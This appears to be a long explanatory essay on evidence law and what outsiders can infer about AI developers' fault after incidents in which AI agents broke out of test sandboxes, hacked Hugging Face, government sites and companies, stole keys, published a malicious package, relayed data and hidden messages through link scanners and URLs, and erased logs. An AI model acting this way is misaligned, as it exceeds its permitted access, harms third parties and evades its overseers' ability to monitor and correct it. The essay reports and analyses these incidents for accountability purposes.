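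Nobody else can repeat the work, which is the strongest reason for caution. If Wijk and colleagues' AI tools misread a group of transcripts, outsiders can't find the mistake by reading the same files. A company can also choose a question it expects to have a comfortable answer, then cite the result as if it covered everything. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this, because it acknowledged in its August report that it was still reviewing its own response. But a casual reader who learned that two respected groups had investigated the break-in could easily assume they had looked for human fault.

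A court can't simply adopt a reviewer's conclusions. A private report is usually hearsay if a party offers it to prove the facts in it, so California would normally need its authors to testify, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them about what they had and hadn't seen. The report is more useful to the state as a guide to which records to demand. For example, Wijk and colleagues describe the missing period before 6 July, and someone should now be reading staff messages from those days.

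A review like Quinn Emanuel's could settle more if OpenAI did not choose the reviewer. It would cover staff messages from late May to 20 July and include interviews with the on-call responders and whoever approved the restart. The reviewer could publish what each of them knew on each date, identifying them by role, and leave a court to decide whether that amounted to recklessness.

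## What can be concluded when the logs are withheld or missing?

A reviewer can read only the records a company still has and agrees to show. Suppose the shopkeeper refuses to hand over her agent's log, or says it no longer exists. The stranger can still ask the hosting company for the server's records, which may be enough to prove that her agent destroyed his folder. He can also ask a court to hold the missing log against her. How much a court can infer from it about her state of mind depends mostly on why the log is missing.

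### What Hugging Face could prove

Hugging Face reconstructed the July break-in from records outside OpenAI's control. While fighting the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox they were using as a base. According to the summary Schneier quotes, it then matched those logs with records from its own servers. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands, but the company decoded most of them. It sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups.

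A smaller victim might not have been able to analyse the logs. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

The result is very good evidence of what the agents did. For example, Dubach notes that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stored credentials and keys, but the agents still got into one file containing 136 keys. Hugging Face also publicly corrected its description of some of the files as answers to the test, later writing only that they appeared to be connected with it.

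The same records contained almost nothing about people. At first, Hugging Face couldn't tell from them whose model had attacked it. Its later timeline, quoted by skybrian, included the sentence "No human directed the individual steps." The speed of the attack supports that, since nobody could have typed so many commands. But a person could have chosen the target and left the rest to the agents, and only OpenAI's records could rule that out. Fortune (2026) observed on 29 July that the exact dates of the attack were public but other key dates were still missing. The dates most relevant to recklessness, 27 June and 7 July, had to come from OpenAI.

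Evidence from outside can prove intent if it includes the instructions. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hacker who installed two coding agents on a server he had broken into. Before cleaning up the machine, the server's owner copied the hacker's working directory, which contained the agents' complete session logs. Investigators could read what the hacker had asked for because the logs included his prompts. The owner had access to these logs because they were on the hacked server, but OpenAI's instructions and staff messages are on its own systems.

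### Traces on the public web

Agents can also leave records with companies that are neither the attacker nor the victim. One such company is urlquery, a security service that opens suspicious links in a browser and publishes a report of what happened. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) studies these records and includes a dataset of about 30,000 scans, dating from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from AI agents. The study was done for the research group Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as one of its assessors.

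*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents would use a link scanner. The agents could fetch web pages but had no full browser. An agent therefore wrote a small program to collect data from a website and put the program in a link to httpbin, a service for testing software. It gave the link to the scanner urlquery, whose browser opened it and ran the program. The program put the data somewhere urlquery would record it, such as the page title, and the agent read it in the published report, where anyone else could read it too.

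Cable and colleagues found that when some agents couldn't get the data they wanted, they tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library (25 and 26 May), the statistics site Data USA (28 May), and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (20 and 21 June). None of these attempts seems to have succeeded. The researchers also traced the use of urlquery back to 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics asked for them directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a program into a web address. They found weaker signs of similar activity in November 2025.

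To identify the operator, Cable and colleagues compared the attempts' targets, tactics and timing with those of a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. The comparison linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to OpenAI, but not the one in New Mexico. OpenAI then confirmed all three, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). The researchers' method therefore gave the right answer in two cases and no answer in the third.

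Other investigators have found more direct links. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) examines more than 16,500 scans of a United Nations trade statistics site. Agents had posted the exact URLs they were scanning to a public wiki whose access logs were available. Of the 54 IP addresses behind those and related wiki entries, 45 had also been used to edit another wiki that OpenAI's agents were known to have used. Some of the agents' pages also had labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", but anyone can type a label, so the shared IP addresses are much stronger evidence.

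Tactics alone will become a less reliable guide as more companies' agents learn them. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case from October in which agents based on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past the bot checks on a US government website. In another case that month, agents searched historical newspapers through urlquery, and the investigators could not identify the model or the operator.

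### Can public traces show what anyone intended?

Outsiders can sometimes work out what a person asked an agent to do. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 200,000 requests that agents sent to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. One request contained "1 OR 1=1", a basic attempt to trick a database into returning everything it holds. But the states, school year and type of data in the requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research. The question asked which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reporting racial harassment.

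The question about school counsellors is useful evidence in OpenAI's favour on intent, because whoever set it presumably didn't want the agent to attack the department. The evidence came from a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to relay their requests, so OpenAI couldn't have edited it. The requests were less informative about the agents' own aims. Just before the attack, agents tried a series of odd values such as -1 and 999, and Cable and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell why without the agents' reasoning. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* reports about 1,000 more messages that agents wrote to one another and hid inside web addresses, so some evidence of their reasoning may be public too.

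For OpenAI's staff, the most important finding is probably the date in March. If the agents were OpenAI's, the company might have discovered the problem by checking outgoing traffic during the four months before the July break-in. That strengthens a claim of negligence. It would support a claim of recklessness only if someone at OpenAI had looked at the traffic, and no public web archive can show whether anyone did.

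Public traces can also miss the worst event. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into the government's Medicare statistics portal in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, after the agent had failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. The attempts against the institute that Cable and colleagues found came more than a day later, so their data seems to have missed the break-in and captured later failed attempts. They had warned that this could happen because urlquery also allows private scans. Majid and colleagues also warned that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible.

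The Australian case did produce one outside record of what OpenAI knew. Documents tabled in parliament in November show that OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 29 days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) cites the BBC for OpenAI's statement that it learned of the breach in August, which is consistent with the documents. The documents could support a complaint that OpenAI was slow to warn a victim, but they don't help establish whether anyone at the company was reckless in June.

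### Three intrusions that the victims had missed

Outside evidence depends on somebody noticing the incident. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

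In all three tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

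In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, so a third party had a record of the attack, but apparently nobody there knew that an AI company's test had caused it. In the last case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

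Anthropic deserves some credit for telling people who would probably never have found out. It began the review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day, notified the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The Record points out that Anthropic's reconstruction rests on evaluation transcripts. These are appropriate evidence of what Claude did, but they can't prove Anthropic's statement that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before the review.

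The transcripts could become evidence against Anthropic. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real, so anyone who read one of those transcripts in the spring would have learned that the test was connected to the internet. The transcripts alone can't show whether anyone did. If nobody read them, that looks like negligence, and Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. An engineer who read one and let the tests continue may have been reckless.

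### What may a court infer from lost records?

If a party fails to keep or produce evidence, a court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against that party. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept a record for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace the record.

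The rule then treats careless and deliberate losses differently. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. Only if the judge finds that the party that lost the record "acted with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the evidence can the judge tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. Gross negligence isn't enough. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that a party can prove this intent on the balance of probabilities.

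If the shopkeeper's agent keeps its log for 30 days and she forgets to turn off automatic deletion when the stranger threatens to sue, the judge might let him tell the jury that the log was deleted. If she instead wipes the log on the evening his letter arrives, the judge could instruct jurors that they may assume the log would have hurt her case.

In 2023, Judge James Donato made the second kind of finding against Google in a dispute over its app store. Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting, and the company left that choice to them even after it had a duty to keep evidence. Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He told the jury that it could, but didn't have to, infer that the missing chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found against the company. An AI company that lets engineers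 discuss incidents in disappearing messages would run the same risk.

The California lawsuits against OpenAI follow state rules, which are similar. California's standard instruction lets jurors infer that evidence was unfavourable to a party that intentionally concealed or destroyed it. Under the state's Evidence Code, jurors should also distrust weaker evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. If OpenAI asked a jury to rely on its published report when it still had the staff messages from 27 June, California could ask for an instruction to distrust the report.

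Under section 913 of the California Evidence Code, however, jurors may not draw any inference from a refusal based on privilege. OpenAI can therefore withhold genuine legal advice about the restart of its tests, and the jury may not treat the refusal as an admission.

Even a successful adverse inference may not settle how serious the fault was. Jurors might infer that the lost messages from 27 June were bad for OpenAI, but that would be true whether the messages proved carelessness or proved that someone ignored a known danger. To show that the second was likely, the plaintiff would need other evidence, such as an engineer's testimony about what the messages contained.

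The agents may also have caused the loss. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) includes "cleaning up after itself" among the steps of the attack on Hugging Face. If an agent erases a file to hide its cheating from a scorer, that doesn't show that the company meant to keep evidence from a court. If OpenAI lost logs this way before it knew about the attack, the harshest sanctions under a rule like 37(e) would be unwarranted. The loss would be harder to defend if OpenAI knew that the agents could erase logs and still didn't copy what remained.

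None of these rules deals well with a log that never existed, because there was nothing to destroy. Yao would partly solve this by making forensic logging part of the care expected from an AI developer, so that a company without logs would be at fault for that alone. This reform seems sensible because it would remove the advantage of keeping poor records, but it would again establish only a lack of care.

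### The crash data that Tesla said it didn't have

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

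The plaintiffs wanted the detailed record that a Tesla makes when it crashes, which includes video and sensor data. Tesla said it didn't have the record. The plaintiffs then hired an expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, to examine a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that he found the data, along with signs that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the record on its servers. Its lawyer Joel Smith told the newspaper that the company hadn't thought it had the data and was glad to have found it because it helped Tesla's case.

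Tesla may have lied, or it may have searched badly. It kept the file on its servers for years when it could have deleted it, which counts against the idea that it lied. But only Tesla could have searched those servers, and it had an obvious interest in finding nothing. Because the data still existed, Rule 37(e), which covers permanent loss, doesn't apply. Other federal rules deal with parties that fail to disclose evidence they have.

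In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who had already settled. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

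The recovered data helped show what the car had detected and done. The punitive damages depended on what Tesla knew about Autopilot's risks and how it had designed and marketed the system, which data from one car couldn't show. Before the trial, Bloom had ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted in reckless disregard of human life. Outsiders can't tell how much the missing data affected the verdict, but the case is a good reason to doubt a company's first statement that a log doesn't exist. The plaintiffs were also lucky to have access to the car's computer. An AI agent usually runs entirely on its developer's machines or in a data centre, so the victim has no device to examine.

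### When the accident itself is evidence

A plaintiff with no logs may be able to rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case that made the phrase famous, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a man walking past. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that he didn't need to, since barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless.

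To use the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur in California, a plaintiff must show that this kind of harm ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, that something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it, and that the plaintiff didn't cause it. The defendant then has to produce evidence that it was careful. This can help the plaintiff a lot when the defendant has all the information. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court let him use the doctrine against the doctors and nurses, who knew what had happened while he was unconscious.

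Hugging Face could argue that it was in a similar position, because OpenAI controlled the agents and their sandbox. The rule is the sort of general, long-established one that Dickinson trusts to cope with new technology. But OpenAI would dispute the first condition, because jurors know how barrels behave but few know how often a carefully built sandbox fails. OpenAI would also point out that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software. The argument for negligence becomes more convincing with each escape, since a second one in the same week is harder to blame on bad luck.

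The doctrine allows a jury to infer carelessness because careful people usually avoid such accidents, but it can't establish recklessness or intent. The barrel would have fallen whether the warehouseman had failed to notice the loose rope or had seen it and ignored it.

### xAI's "unauthorized modification"

When the logs are private, a company can also offer an explanation that nobody else can check. xAI did this after Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which broke the company's internal policies, and the person had bypassed its normal review process.

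The explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for xAI, because it attributes the change to one employee's misconduct rather than to a political choice by the company. xAI didn't name the person, publish the change or release the record of who had approved it. A company whose senior managers had ordered the change might well have issued the same statement, so the statement alone barely helps to distinguish the two possibilities.

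xAI could have settled much of this with a few lines from its own records. If the normal process requires a second employee's approval, the entry for 14 May should show that nobody gave it. xAI instead promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. Publishing the prompts was a good reform and lets outsiders compare later versions. It didn't reveal who had made this change or why.

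Even if xAI's account is true, it is only a partial defence. A company that lets one person rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users, in the middle of the night and without anyone else's approval, may have been negligent. This was also xAI's second such explanation in three months. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without asking. That earlier incident makes it hard for xAI to claim that it had never considered the risk.

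### How much does silence prove?

A company's refusal to publish its logs is usually a very weak sign of guilt, because innocent companies also have trade secrets and customer data to protect, and lawyers who advise against disclosure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of reckless companies would keep their logs private after an incident, and 80% of merely negligent ones would too. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1. A juror who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the company was reckless should raise that to only 22%.

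The same method gives very different results for other kinds of behaviour. All the percentages in this table are invented too.

| What the company did | Reckless companies that would do it | Negligent companies that would do it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of recklessness, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its logs private | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Published them in full | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 11% |
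| Lost them through routine deletion before any dispute | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Defied a court order to produce them | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| Deleted them after a demand to preserve them | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |

If nearly every company withholds its logs, a company's decision to publish all of them is stronger evidence about whether it acted deliberately than a decision to withhold them would be.

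The last row depends heavily on the 2% figure. A merely negligent company might also delete its logs, since negligence can cost it a lot of money. If 10% of negligent companies would do so, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 33%. Deliberate deletion is strong evidence that a company feared what was in its logs, but it doesn't necessarily show that it feared a finding of recklessness. Showing that requires other facts, such as which messages were deleted. An engineer who deleted only her conversation with the manager who approved the restart would look much worse than one who deleted everything from that month.

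No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has deleted any logs since the 15 attorneys general told it to keep them. California's complaint is about withholding. A company that resists a subpoena falls somewhere between the first row and the fourth, depending on how good its objections are. Until a judge rules on them, an observer should infer little from the dispute.

### Choosing what to show

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives an economic argument for reading silence more harshly, showing how buyers can infer from a seller's silence that its product is poor. If ten companies have logs rated from 1 (terrible) to 10 (spotless), the company with a 10 publishes, since otherwise people will assume it is average. The average of the remaining nine is then only 5, so the company with a 9 publishes as well. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish.

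The argument assumes that publishing has no drawbacks and that people can verify what they read. Publishing an AI agent's logs can expose stolen credentials, methods of attack and the names of victims, so even the company with a 9 may prefer to keep them private. Milgrom's reasoning works better for records that are easy and safe to release. The date on which an engineer closed an alert is one such record, and the approval entry for xAI's change to its prompt probably was too. Refusing to release records like these invites more suspicion than withholding even a large number of transcripts.

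Partial disclosure is harder to judge because the company chooses what to release. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, from the run in which Claude published the malicious package. That was not the most serious case, and the model in that run, Mythos 5, had at least convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The four Opus 4.7 transcripts, in which the model recognised a real company and carried on, stayed private. Anthropic reasonably explained that releasing more could harm the organisations affected. It had already described the worse case, and it planned to let METR read all the transcripts. Still, someone who read only the released transcript would get a milder impression of Claude's behaviour than someone who read them all.

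When a company releases only some of its records, a good test is whether its reason for withholding the rest also applies to what it released. If OpenAI published a message in which an engineer called the rebuilt package service safe, it could hardly claim that her other messages about the same repair were too sensitive to show. In court, it might not be able to withhold them. Under section 356 of the California Evidence Code, when one side puts part of a conversation or document into evidence, the other side can bring in the rest on the same subject. If the engineer's next message was "but I wouldn't restart yet", the jury could hear that too.
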